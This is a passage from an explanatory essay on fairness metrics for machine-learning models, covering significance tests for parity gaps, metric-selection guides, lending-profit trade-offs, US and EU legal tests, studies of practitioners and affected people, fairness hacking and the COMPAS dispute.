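Their correction applies to the variance, not to the largest violation, which is what ABCFair reports. Defrance and colleagues average each result over five random splits of the data, which makes the results steadier but doesn't remove the upward bias. Their census datasets have between 620,000 and 3.2 million records, so the bias is probably small there except in rare combinations of attributes. It could be large in their SchoolPerformance dataset, which has 856 records.

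### Deciding whether a gap matters

Ferrara and colleagues propose replacing fixed limits with a statistical test. A model violates demographic parity for a group if the group's selection rate differs from everyone else's by more than chance would plausibly explain. For large groups, they use a confidence interval like the one above. If fewer than 30 people in the group, or outside it, received either decision, they switch to a Bayesian method. It first treats all possible rates as equally plausible, then updates on the observed counts and draws many plausible values of the gap. They count the gap as a violation if the middle 95% of these values excludes zero.

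They also work out when a group is too small for any test to detect a disadvantage. If the model rejects half of the population, a group of 10 needs at least 9 rejections to show a significant disadvantage. If it rejects 90% of the population, even a group with no approvals needs at least 35 members.

A significance test has the opposite weakness in large samples. With half a million people in each group, a gap of 0.3 percentage points would be statistically significant, though few people would think it worth fixing. The user still has to decide how large a gap matters.

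Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, give a rule that recommends mitigating the gap, collecting more data, monitoring, or doing nothing. The rule uses the size of the measured gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds a chosen limit, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of people in the smaller group whose true label is positive.

In their simulations, acting on the measured gap alone produced false alarms in 37% of cases without an important bias and missed 16% of the important biases. Their rule reduced these figures to 4% and 5%. But the average loss from its decisions, by their own measure, was only 19% lower, which suggests that the rule often postpones a decision and that postponing also adds to the loss. In 38 audits of standard datasets, using the gap alone led to 32 recommendations to mitigate. Their rule kept 8 of those recommendations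 and changed 20 to collecting more data and 4 to monitoring. It did poorly where important biases were very rare, because it delayed decisions too long to gather evidence.

None of these methods determines how large a difference is acceptable. Researchers commonly accept a difference below 0.1, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes as a convention and not a binding legal standard. This limit is lenient when rates are low, because a model that selects 9% of one group and 1% of another would pass.

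Limits also don't carry over from one measure to another. Ferrara and colleagues cite the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on hiring, as an example of a 0.2 limit on the difference, but the rule requires a ratio of at least 0.8. The loan model, with a difference of 0.18 and a ratio of 0.64, would meet the first limit but not the second. The violation limit that matches a ratio of 0.8 depends on group sizes. A violation of at most 0.11 guarantees a ratio of at least 0.8, but a model with a ratio of exactly 0.8 can have a violation of almost 0.25.

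Defrance and colleagues assume that each real application has its own limit. Since they can't know these limits when designing a benchmark, they report the best performance each method achieves under three limits, which they call "arbitrary". For demographic parity on soft scores, their intersectional limits are 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50. Even the strictest would allow people with one combination of attributes to have an average score 20% below the overall average.

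## Matching the statistic to the use of the model

Users can't measure a violation until they choose which statistic should be equal. Many researchers argue that this choice should depend on how people will use the model, because errors do different harm in different uses, some true labels are more trustworthy than others, and people have a right to expect different things from different kinds of decisions.

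### Testing the argument from context

The harm of an error depends on how the model is used. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) presents a toolkit for checking models for disparities and separates actions that assist people from actions that punish them. If a city uses a model to choose which tenants get help to avoid homelessness, leaving out a tenant who needs the help does more harm than including one who doesn't. If the city instead uses a model to choose which homes to inspect, and fines the owners for violations, wrongly choosing someone is the more harmful error.

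However, people involved in the same decision can weigh the errors differently. *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems* (Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng, 2023) uses the example of diabetes screening. A missed case harms the patient, while an unnecessary test does the patient little harm but wastes the programme's money. The patient would therefore compare false negative rates, and the programme's administrator would compare false positive rates. The false negative rate is the share of truly positive people whom the model classifies as negative. It is 100% minus the true positive rate, so if one is equal across groups, the other is too.

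Some labels are more trustworthy than others. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, point out that a laboratory can establish whether a tumour is malignant, whereas a new crime lies in the future and the police may never detect it. Also, nobody can observe whether a detained person would have reoffended if released. But distrust of the labels does not by itself justify equal selection rates. Even if the records exaggerate the difference between two groups, the true base rates may still differ, so the user needs evidence or a moral reason to treat them as equal.

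Data can't settle the moral question of what people have a right to expect. A bank can reasonably refuse a loan to someone who won't repay it, but it is much harder to defend a hospital that refuses a cancer patient because the treatment may cause expensive side effects.

The premises support the conclusion that no one statistic suits every use, but not that each use has exactly one suitable statistic. Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which error matters more. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, add that some uses may have no morally appropriate statistic among the standard ones.

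### Where each statistic fits and where it misleads

**Selection rate.** Calculating a selection rate doesn't require labels, so it is a natural choice when the labels are suspect. Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on managers' past ratings, and the managers rated women lower than men for the same work. True positive rates based on those ratings would leave out many capable women. Ruf and Detyniecki also suggest equal selection rates for a university that wants to admit more students from disadvantaged backgrounds and sees their weaker schooling as an injustice rather than a personal shortcoming.

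Equal selection rates can hide bad decisions, as in the earlier example of a bank that lends to the group B applicants least likely to repay. They can also be inappropriate when the base rates really differ. About 99% of breast cancers occur in women, so a screening model that flagged men and women equally often would miss cancers in women, flag large numbers of healthy men, or both.

Comparing **true positive rates** suits decisions where the main harm is a missed benefit, such as a loan denied to someone who would repay it or a disease left undiagnosed. Requiring equal true positive rates never rules out a perfectly accurate model, whereas requiring equal selection rates can.

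Equal true positive rates can mislead when a positive decision may hurt the person who receives it. In the loan example, the true positive rate is 80% in both groups, but half the borrowers in group B default, compared with a fifth in group A. If a default ruins a borrower's credit record, group B gains far less from the bank's lending than one would infer from the equal rates.

**False positive rate.** When a positive decision is a punishment, the false positive rate is the share of undeserving people who are punished. In pretrial detention, a positive decision means the court detains the defendant, and a positive label means the defendant would reoffend if released. If false positive rates are equal, defendants who wouldn't reoffend have the same chance of detention in every group.

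But equal rates can produce unequal numbers of needless detentions. Suppose the two tables in the loan example describe defendants instead of applicants. The false positive rate is 20% in both groups, yet the court needlessly detains 10 of the 100 defendants in group A and 16 of the 100 in group B, because group B has more people who wouldn't reoffend.

**Precision.** Equal precision is suitable when a positive decision leads to a costly or intrusive intervention. If an insurer investigates claims that a model flags as fraudulent, equal precision means the flags are right equally often for men and for women. Saleiro and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a model that flagged police officers at risk of an adverse incident, such as an unjustified use of force, so that their department could offer them training or counselling. They compared precision and false omission rates, and found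 that flags were wrong more often for divorced officers and, to a lesser extent, for African American officers.

A bank can sometimes achieve equal precision only by turning away its best applicants. Suppose group A has ten applicants who are certain to repay and ten with a 60% chance, while all twenty in group B have a 60% chance. If the bank approves everyone, its expected precision is 80% in A and 60% in B. It can't raise precision in B, because everyone there carries the same risk, and it has no riskier applicants to add in A. To equalise expected precision while lending to both groups, it has to reject all ten of A's safest applicants. Rejecting only some of them would narrow the gap but not close it. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, note that when a decision maker has to equalise precision or false omission rates, the best rule for them may favour people with a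 lower chance of success.

The **false omission rate** suits decisions that can leave people without help they need. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model for an HIV clinic that predicted which patients would drop out of care. The clinic could offer extra support to about 10% of its patients. Among patients the model did not select, 8.9% of men and 5.7% of women dropped out. Under rules designed to imitate clinicians' judgment, the figures were 10% and 6.4%. The model's rates were lower for both sexes, and the gap narrowed from 3.6 percentage points to 3.2, but the rate for men was still 1.56 times the rate for women.

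The false omission rate is much less useful when places are very scarce. In another audit, Saleiro and colleagues examined a model that chose 150 people for preventive help from about 400,000 who had repeatedly been through a US city's criminal justice system. They judged false negative rates inappropriate with so few places and instead compared false omission rates, which were 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people.

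However, a random choice would have been right 4.4% of the time, which implies that about 17,600 of the 400,000 people reoffended. The model's 150 choices included only about 110 of them. Each group's false omission rate was therefore almost identical to its base rate, and this would have been true whichever 150 people the model chose. Lowering the false omission rate for African Americans to the rate for white people would have taken about 2,000 places, even if every place went to an African American who would otherwise have reoffended.

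*Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (2020) offers a better answer to the same problem. It proposes equal true positive rates for a supportive programme that also had too few places. If the programme can reach only 1% of the people who need it, it should reach 1% of those in need in every group. A programme of any size can aim for this. The comparison has to use true positive rates because false negative rates of 99% and 98% have a ratio close to 1, even though one group is twice as likely to get help.

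### Published guides

Before they released Aequitas, Saleiro and colleagues asked data scientists and policymakers to try it. Both groups complained that the toolkit had too many metrics and no guidance on which to use. In response, the team worked with policymakers to design a decision tree called the Fairness Tree. Others have since adopted the idea. For example, the City of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* (2022) uses a fairness tree to select a metric for the city's own models.

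With the Aequitas tree, the user first decides whether anyone will act on the model's predictions and whether the action will help or hurt people. If the action could hurt people or is very expensive, the user compares false positive rates or precision. If it mainly helps them, the user compares false negative rates or false omission rates. The choice within each pair depends on whom the user is concerned about. For helpful actions, the false negative rate is calculated among everyone in need, and the false omission rate among everyone the model did not select.

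The AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean organisation that publishes tools for testing AI, has adapted the tree into three questions:

1. Does fairness in this use mean equal representation, avoiding wrong predictions, or making correct ones?
2. Is the main concern qualified or unqualified people, and is it that they get the opportunity or that they don't?
3. Does the final decision depend heavily on the model?

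Its example is a hiring model whose user cares most about correct predictions and about qualified candidates getting the job. A person makes the final decision. The matching fairness criterion in this example is equal true positive rates. Its glossary swaps the definitions of the false negative and false positive rates.

Ruf and Detyniecki's Fairness Compass is a longer decision tree. Its main steps are as follows.

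1. *Policy.* If a law or policy calls for equal representation, the user compares selection rates or absolute numbers. Suppose ten women and two men apply for a job. Equal numbers could mean interviewing two of each, while equal rates could mean interviewing five women and one man.
2. *Base rates.* If the base rates are equal, or the user thinks that a difference reflects flawed data or past injustice, the user again compares selection rates.
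3. *Labels.* If the labels are unreliable and nobody can correct them, the answer is also selection rates. The user may allow for a legitimate explanation, such as a difference in hours worked when predicting salaries.
4. *Precision or true positive rate.* Precision usually matters more when a positive decision is a punishment, and the true positive rate when it brings help.
5. *Output.* The user decides whether to check scores or yes-or-no decisions. With scores, the options include calibration within groups and equal average scores among people with the same true label.
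6. *Errors.* For decisions, a user who has chosen the true positive rate in step 4 now decides whether both kinds of error matter. If both do, the answer is equalized odds. If only one does, it is equal opportunity or equal false positive rates.

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, start instead from features of real uses, such as whether true labels exist, whether base rates differ, how serious each type of error is and whether a regulation applies. They then examine how each fairness notion behaves under these conditions and summarise the results in a decision diagram. Their survey also covers individual and causal fairness, so a user may end up with a criterion that doesn't require any statistic to be equal across groups.

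To compare the guides, suppose a bank approves loans automatically. No quota applies, base rates differ, and the bank trusts its repayment records. Under the Aequitas tree, a loan counts as help, so the bank compares either true positive rates or false omission rates. Using the Compass, the bank chooses equal opportunity, or equalized odds if it considers both kinds of error serious. The features that Makhlouf and colleagues list overlap heavily with the Compass's steps, and here they also favor a statistic that uses the labels.

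The AI Verify questions could lead to a different statistic. The third question determines whether the denominator is the true labels or the model's predictions, so a bank that decides automatically would compare precision, while a bank whose loan officers decide would compare true positive rates. This difference is hard to justify, since a rejected applicant who would have repaid loses the same loan whether the model or a loan officer decides.

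A single guide can also recommend different statistics after small changes in the user's answers. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) follows two paths through the Compass for the same loan case. One ends in demographic parity and the other in equal false positive rates, which the paper favours because of evidence that lending can have unequal long-term effects. The result depends on which features of the model the user decides matter most for fairness, which is largely the question the Compass was meant to answer.

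The guides disagree more about pretrial detention. Under the Aequitas rule, a court could compare false positive rates or precision, and Ghani and colleagues' slides give false positive rates for punitive decisions. The Compass favours precision for punishments. But Ruf and Detyniecki also give reoffending as an example of a label that isn't immediately available, and for such labels the Compass leads to selection rates before the user reaches the question about punishment.

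The guides are still useful for recording why a team chose a statistic, so that others can challenge its reasons. Ghani and colleagues describe their tree as a starting point for a conversation between experts, policymakers and the people affected. The tree can't replace that conversation because, like the other guides, it needs moral judgments as inputs.

### Deriving the statistic from benefits and claims

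Baumann and colleagues make those judgments explicit by replacing the choice from a list of statistics with four decisions for the user: how much each outcome benefits or harms the people affected, which groups to compare, who has an equal claim to the benefit, and what counts as a just distribution of it.

Four numbers represent the benefits. For a loan, w₁₁ is the benefit of getting the loan and repaying it, w₁₀ of getting it and defaulting, w₀₁ of being refused when one would have repaid, and w₀₀ of being refused when one would have defaulted. Any of them can be negative.

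Suppose the user decides that only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, and that justice requires the same average benefit for these people in every group. In group *k*, a share TPRₖ of them get a loan and the rest don't, so their average benefit is

w₁₁TPRₖ + w₀₁(1 − TPRₖ) = w₀₁ + (w₁₁ − w₀₁)TPRₖ.

If w₁₁ and w₀₁ are the same in every group and differ from each other, the average benefits are equal exactly when the true positive rates are equal, a criterion called equal opportunity. The user doesn't need to know how valuable a loan is, only that its value to people who would repay is the same in every group.

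The other statistics follow from different choices about claims and benefits. Those below all require equal average benefits and assume that the relevant benefits don't depend on the group.

| Equal statistic | People with an equal claim | Assumption about benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Everyone | They depend only on the decision |
| True positive rate | People with a positive label | A yes and a no have different values for them |
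| False positive rate | People with a negative label | A yes and a no have different values for them |
| Precision | People who got a yes | The value of a yes depends on the label |
| False omission rate | People who got a no | The value of a no depends on the label |

The table helps show which assumptions are hard to defend. For example, equal precision compares only people the bank has already approved, and it is unclear why someone's claim should depend on the decision whose fairness is in question.

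Equal opportunity also depends on assumptions that people can reasonably reject. Baumann and colleagues mention that it ignores what happens to people who default, and that it requires equality even if every group ends up worse off. Suppose instead that every applicant has a claim, and that a repaid loan is worth 1 to the applicant, a default −1, and a refusal 0. In the loan example, the average benefit is then (40 − 10)/100 = 0.3 in group A and (16 − 16)/100 = 0 in group B, even though the model satisfies equal opportunity.

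A user can also choose an aim other than equality. One is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, an aim Baumann and colleagues connect with the philosopher John Rawls. Others are to give that group's benefit extra weight or to make sure every group reaches a minimum level.

They show why this matters with a hypothetical cancer drug. It cures everyone but causes serious side effects in some patients, more often in a minority group. On a scale of healthy years lost, a cure without side effects scores 0, no treatment scores −0.4 and treatment with side effects scores −0.8. A patient whose chance of avoiding side effects is *p* has an expected score of −0.8(1 − *p*) with treatment, which is better than −0.4 only if *p* is above 0.5. The hospital treats exactly these patients, so it treats a smaller share of the minority.

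Equal treatment rates would leave some minority patients worse off here, though many people would demand them because the risk of side effects doesn't make anyone less deserving of a cure. To raise the minority's rate, the hospital would have to treat patients with *p* below 0.5. A patient with *p* = 0.3 would go from −0.4 to an expected −0.56. If the hospital also treated fewer majority patients, those it turned away would be worse off too. Under the rule that favours the worst-off group, the hospital would keep its original policy, which already gives minority patients the best expected result.

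The main difficulty is choosing the numbers. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that defining benefits is hard in practice and offer no general method for doing it. Like the standard statistics, their framework can miss unfairness within a group, and it doesn't cover theories that judge a distribution by how it came about, such as Robert Nozick's.

Once a user has settled the benefits and claims, Wilms and Heitz's results show how to get the best trade-offs between the decision maker's goals and this kind of fairness. They prove that, if decisions may depend on group membership, these trade-offs come from applying group-specific thresholds to each person's probability of a positive label. This holds whether developers change the data, the training or the outputs. Some of these thresholds are upper limits, which exclude the people most likely to succeed, as in the precision example.

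### What the choice costs a lender

Hardt and colleagues estimated how much profit a lender would lose under different fairness criteria. They used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, and compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They counted a person as defaulting if that person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months.

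Lenders commonly required a score of 620, which corresponded to an 18% default rate, for their best loan rates. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed a lender that makes money on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. For this lender, a loan to someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who wouldn't. They then calculated the most profitable thresholds under each criterion.

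| Criterion | What the lender must do | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; it may set any threshold for each race | 100% |
| Race-blind | Use the same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Accept the same share of non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Also accept the same share of defaulters in each group | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Accept the same share of each group | 69.8% |

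The race-blind rule barely reduced profit, but it left Black non-defaulters much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. Equal opportunity eliminated the disadvantage and reduced profit by 7.2%, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity.

Equalized odds cost the lender more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default more accurately for white borrowers than for the other groups. Under equal opportunity, the lender could use this extra accuracy to avoid lending to white borrowers who would default, but equalized odds required it to predict as poorly for every group as for the group whose defaults were hardest to predict. The lender also lent more cautiously under equalized odds, so non-defaulters of all races found it slightly harder to get a loan.

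The exact percentages apply only to this lender and these data. Hardt and colleagues counted defaults on any account because the higher rate made the differences between the criteria easier to see. At the same score, the chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2%. They also measured the lender's profit, not the effect on borrowers. Every criterion except the race-blind one required the lender to use race in its decisions, which the law may not allow.

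If a score predicted repayment perfectly, the lender could satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds without losing profit, but demographic parity would still reduce profit wherever repayment rates differed between groups.

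## Who chooses the statistic, and what they choose

ABCFair leaves the choice of statistic to practitioners, and the published guides are written for teams that weigh benefits and harms before choosing. Many teams have less freedom to choose, or make little use of the freedom they have. A law may already specify a statistic, or the team's software may calculate only a few. The people affected by a model's decisions rarely have a say in the choice, and when researchers ask them, they often want something that a parity benchmark doesn't measure.

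### Legal tests

US agencies have used a parity statistic in employment since 1978, when they adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is below 80% of the highest group rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010).

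Suppose the two groups in the loan example are job applicants. The ratio of their selection rates is 0.32/0.50, or 0.64, so the model fails even though it satisfies equalized odds. To pass without changing group A's rate, the employer would have to select 40 people from group B instead of 32. A model that made no errors would select 50% of A and 20% of B, a ratio of only 0.4.

Failing the test doesn't prove discrimination, because an employer can still show that the selection procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The guidelines also let agencies disregard a large gap based on very few people, or pursue a smaller one that is both statistically and practically significant. The rule helps agencies decide which procedures to examine, but it doesn't fully define fair hiring.

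New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, uses a similar ratio. Employers that rely heavily on software to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Group B's impact ratio would again be 0.64. But the law sets no minimum, so the employer could publish this figure and keep using the software.

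For software that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This can miss a large gap among the top candidates. In an earlier example, half of group A scored 0.9 and half of group B scored 0.6, while everyone else scored 0.1. If the groups are equally large, the median is 0.35, so half of each group scores above it and the impact ratio is a perfect 1. An employer who interviewed only the top quarter of candidates would interview nobody from group B.

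The four-fifths rule is part of disparate-impact law, which can hold an employer liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the harm was unintended. The federal government has been retreating from this doctrine since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the opinion's main argument is that liability for statistical disparities pushes employers into race-conscious hiring. Under the opinion, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. The person suing must show that the specific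 practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that would reduce it.

Former leaders of the agencies have disputed the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has long let the disparate-impact provisions stand alongside the ban on intentional discrimination. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

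The opinion doesn't change the statute. It is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Workers can still sue under federal and state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC also plans to rescind interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, which would take effect in January 2027 and leave other agencies' use of the guidelines unchanged. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports that employers file on the demographic make-up of their workforces.

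Since 1991, the federal statute has prohibited employers from using different cutoff scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. An employer that wants to raise its ratio therefore takes a legal risk if it uses separate thresholds, the usual form of post-processing.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. It doesn't specify a statistic or set an equivalent of the four-fifths limit, so a provider has to decide which groups to compare, on which statistic, and how large a gap to accept. Providers may process sensitive information such as ethnicity to detect and reduce bias, under strict safeguards, when no other data would be enough. The Act as passed in 2024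 applied the Article 10 duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit systems.

### What development teams do

In 2022, Michael Madaio and colleagues published a study based on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. According to Fan and Wang's summary, fairness evaluations routinely stalled because teams didn't know which metric to trust, which groups to analyse separately, or how much data was enough.

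Teams often choose the statistic by habit. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier research and report that experts favour popular measures that are easy to implement, and sometimes take one from their organisation's standard set or reuse one from a previous evaluation. Experts often apply the same measure to every sensitive attribute. Nearly half of the existing studies on reducing unfairness use only one measure. Experts also borrow their limits on acceptable disparity, typically a ratio of at least 0.8 or a difference of at most 10 percentage points. The 0.8 ratio comes from a rule for finding suspicious hiring procedures, but teams that treat it as a pass mark are using it to define fairness, often for decisions unrelated to hiring.

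A company that reuses the same statistic every year can see whether its models are improving, and its staff learn how to interpret the result. But a statistic chosen for a loan model may be a poor choice for a fraud model.

Users who aren't specialists depend even more on their software. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) used hiring data to test eight popular tools that automate much of the work of building a model. Four were code libraries and four had graphical interfaces intended for people such as human resources staff. Very few displayed measures such as the difference in selection rates between groups, so a manager who uses one of these tools may never learn that there is a statistic to choose. Users of the code libraries often had to write their own code or install another package to get these measures. Narayanan chose graphical tools with free or research versions, so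 some paid versions may offer more.

### What affected people choose

Luo and colleagues gave this choice to 30 people without AI training who might apply for a loan. They showed participants a model that rated applicants' credit as good or bad. The model, trained on the German Credit dataset (1,000 records with 20 features each), was right 76% of the time. In sessions of nearly two hours, participants selected the features on which they thought the model should not discriminate, matched each to a fairness measure, and said how much unfairness they would accept. They could use any of eight existing measures or describe their own.

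The researchers analysed the answers of 26 participants, who made 128 pairings of a feature with a measure.

| Measure | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A measure of the participant's own | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional demographic parity | 18 |
| Consistency | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| False positive parity or predictive parity | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

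Consistency and counterfactual fairness both concern individuals. Consistency requires similar people to get similar outcomes. Counterfactual fairness, as the researchers presented it, requires a person's outcome to stay the same when only one feature changes, which is simpler than the causal definition of the same name. Only 51 of the 128 pairings (40%) used an existing measure that compares groups, although many of the participants' own measures combined a group comparison with an individual one.

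Six of the 26 participants used the same measure throughout, and the other 20 used two, three or four, depending on the feature. For age, the most common choice was counterfactual fairness, because participants thought age should make no difference. For foreign-worker status, it was equalized odds, which some participants liked because it covers both creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants.

Participants also worried about more features than experts who use this dataset, who often check only age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Participants chose six features on average. Fifteen of them included whether the applicant had given a telephone number, and one called its use in a credit rating "nonsense".

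Participants did not choose demographic parity, although experts use it more than almost any other measure. The published guides wouldn't necessarily recommend it here either, because they generally favour measures that use the labels when the labels are trustworthy, and participants could see who had good credit according to the data.

Participants set strict limits, averaging 6% for counterfactual fairness on age and 3.2% for equalized odds on foreign workers, well below the 10% or 20% that experts often allow. These numbers are hard to compare, because a 5% deviation doesn't mean the same thing for every measure. Participants also didn't have to give up accuracy, or anything else, for a stricter limit. And sampling error would have made a 3% limit hard to check on this model's test set of 200 people.

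In a follow-up study, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people to describe fairness in their own words before seeing any measures. The participants then turned their ideas into 47 criteria that a computer could check, with help from a researcher and a software prototype. Only 15 used an existing measure unchanged. Eight combined existing measures and required the model to satisfy all of them, and six were new measures of the model's outcomes.

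The remaining 18 criteria, the largest category, concerned how the model reached its decisions. Ten excluded certain features from training. Others allowed a feature but limited its influence, or required credit history to matter most. No output statistic can express these criteria. As with fairness through unawareness, a model could satisfy all of them and still have very different selection rates across groups.

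The two studies' results differ partly because of their design. In the first, the researchers excluded four of the 30 recruits because those four judged fairness by which features the model should use. The follow-up's prototype had a section for such criteria, and 12 of the 18 participants created at least one. Two participants in the follow-up also combined demographic parity, which nobody had chosen in the first study, with counterfactual fairness.

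Both studies show that some people without technical training can specify detailed fairness criteria when they have time and help, and that a menu of group statistics omits things they care about. The studies can't show how common these views are. Even if the 26 participants had been a random sample, the fact that six used a single measure would be consistent with about 11% to 42% of the population doing so. But the researchers recruited through social media and a university, and 29 of the 30 recruits had a degree. The 128 pairings don't make the sample larger, because each person's choices are related.

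Even a representative survey would leave open how to combine people's answers. Luo and colleagues suggest taking the most popular pairings, asking people to negotiate, or trying to satisfy everyone at once. They point out that the most popular choice may reflect society's prejudices, and that negotiation is slow and may end in deadlock.

### Choosing after seeing the results

A developer who is free to choose the statistic can choose it dishonestly. Suppose the developer of the loan model calculates the seven statistics in the earlier table, then reports only the true positive rate, the false positive rate and accuracy. Every reported number is correct and each reported gap is zero, but a reader wouldn't learn about the 30-point gap in precision.

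Kristof Meding and Thilo Hagendorff called this fairness hacking in a 2024 paper, by analogy with p-hacking, in which scientists try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. They distinguish two forms. In inter-metric hacking, the developer searches for a measure on which the model looks fair, as in the loan example. In intra-metric hacking, the developer keeps the measure but adds or removes sensitive attributes. The second form can make a large difference, since in the ABCFair census task the untreated model's violation was about ten times as large with intersectional groups as with two broad ones.

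With seven statistics, three ways to define groups, hard or soft outputs, and three measures of distance from parity, a developer has 126 possible results to choose from. Sampling error makes a favorable result easier to find, because a biased model may pass some of the tests by luck. A model with a 10% chance of passing each of ten independent tests would pass at least one 65% of the time. Real fairness statistics are correlated, so the chance would usually be lower.

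Jan Simson, Florian Pfisterer and Christoph Kern (2024) showed how much these choices can matter, using a method from psychology called multiverse analysis. They listed decisions developers make when building and evaluating a model, then calculated fairness and performance for each combination. In their case study, which predicted who has public health coverage in the United States, the same model could get very different fairness scores depending only on how they evaluated it. Someone who saw all the results could have picked one that made a discriminatory model look fair.

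One remedy is to choose the statistic, the groups and the acceptable gap before seeing any results, and to record the choice where others can check it. This works only if the developer hasn't already tested the model in private, so an outside auditor may need to hold the test data. An early choice can also be a bad one. For example, a team that had committed to the false omission rate for the programme with 150 places would have needed to change its plan. It could add a better statistic later if it explained why and still reported the original result.

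A law that specifies the statistic, as Local Law 144 does, prevents developers from choosing a more favorable one. It also gives employers a reason to improve that statistic rather than others, even when a different one would better reflect the harm.

The other remedy is to report every statistic. Narayanan did this when testing the hiring tools, arguing that each measure captures a different concern and that no model can generally satisfy them all when base rates differ. A full report makes it harder to hide a bad result, but it lets critics pick the worst number, much as hacking lets developers pick the best one. False alarms also become more likely. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, a perfectly fair model would have a 64% chance of failing at least one. Stricter significance levels reduce this risk but make real disparities easier to miss, especially in small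 groups.

Long reports are also hard to read. In the first study by Luo and colleagues, nine of the participants found that the different measures took considerable time and effort to understand, even with a researcher in the room. A developer can make a full report easier to use by naming one main statistic in advance, explaining the choice, and listing the others separately.

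## What choosing one statistic rules out

A benchmark can report every statistic, but when base rates differ between groups, parity on some statistics rules out parity on others for almost any useful model. Testing researchers knew this in the 1970s, but the conflict became widely known in 2016 through the dispute over COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending.

The news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS risk scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants had been rated medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had been rated low risk. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, rejected the conclusion that the score was racially biased. It relied on precision, which was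 nearly equal for the two groups. Of the defendants rated medium or high risk, about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

ProPublica's data contained a mistake, but the mistake doesn't explain the disagreement. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the dataset included too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This affects precision, which depends on the proportion of reoffenders. It has little effect on the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people who didn't reoffend, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only among people who did.

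### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

The earlier formula for a group's selection rate, π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, equals FPR + π(TPR − FPR). If a model satisfies equalized odds, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR).

In the loan example, the gap is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2), or the 18 points found earlier. If the base rates differ, the gap is zero only when TPR equals FPR, so qualified and unqualified applicants are equally likely to get a loan.

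*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an example of such a model. A bank screens mortgage applications from experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and young workers, 10% of whom would. In each group, it accepts 30% of those who would repay on time and 30% of those who would not. The model satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but the bank could do as well by accepting 30% of applicants at random. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking base rates before relying on demographic parity, which many legal frameworks use.

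Smola and Smola extend the result to models that come close to both criteria. In each group,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in TPR or FPR) / gap in base rates.

The loan model is exactly at this limit, since 0.18/0.3 = 0.6. The bank could reduce the selection gap to 9 points without making the model worse at telling good applicants from bad, but there would then be a gap of at least 9 points in TPR or FPR.

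### Equal error rates and equal precision

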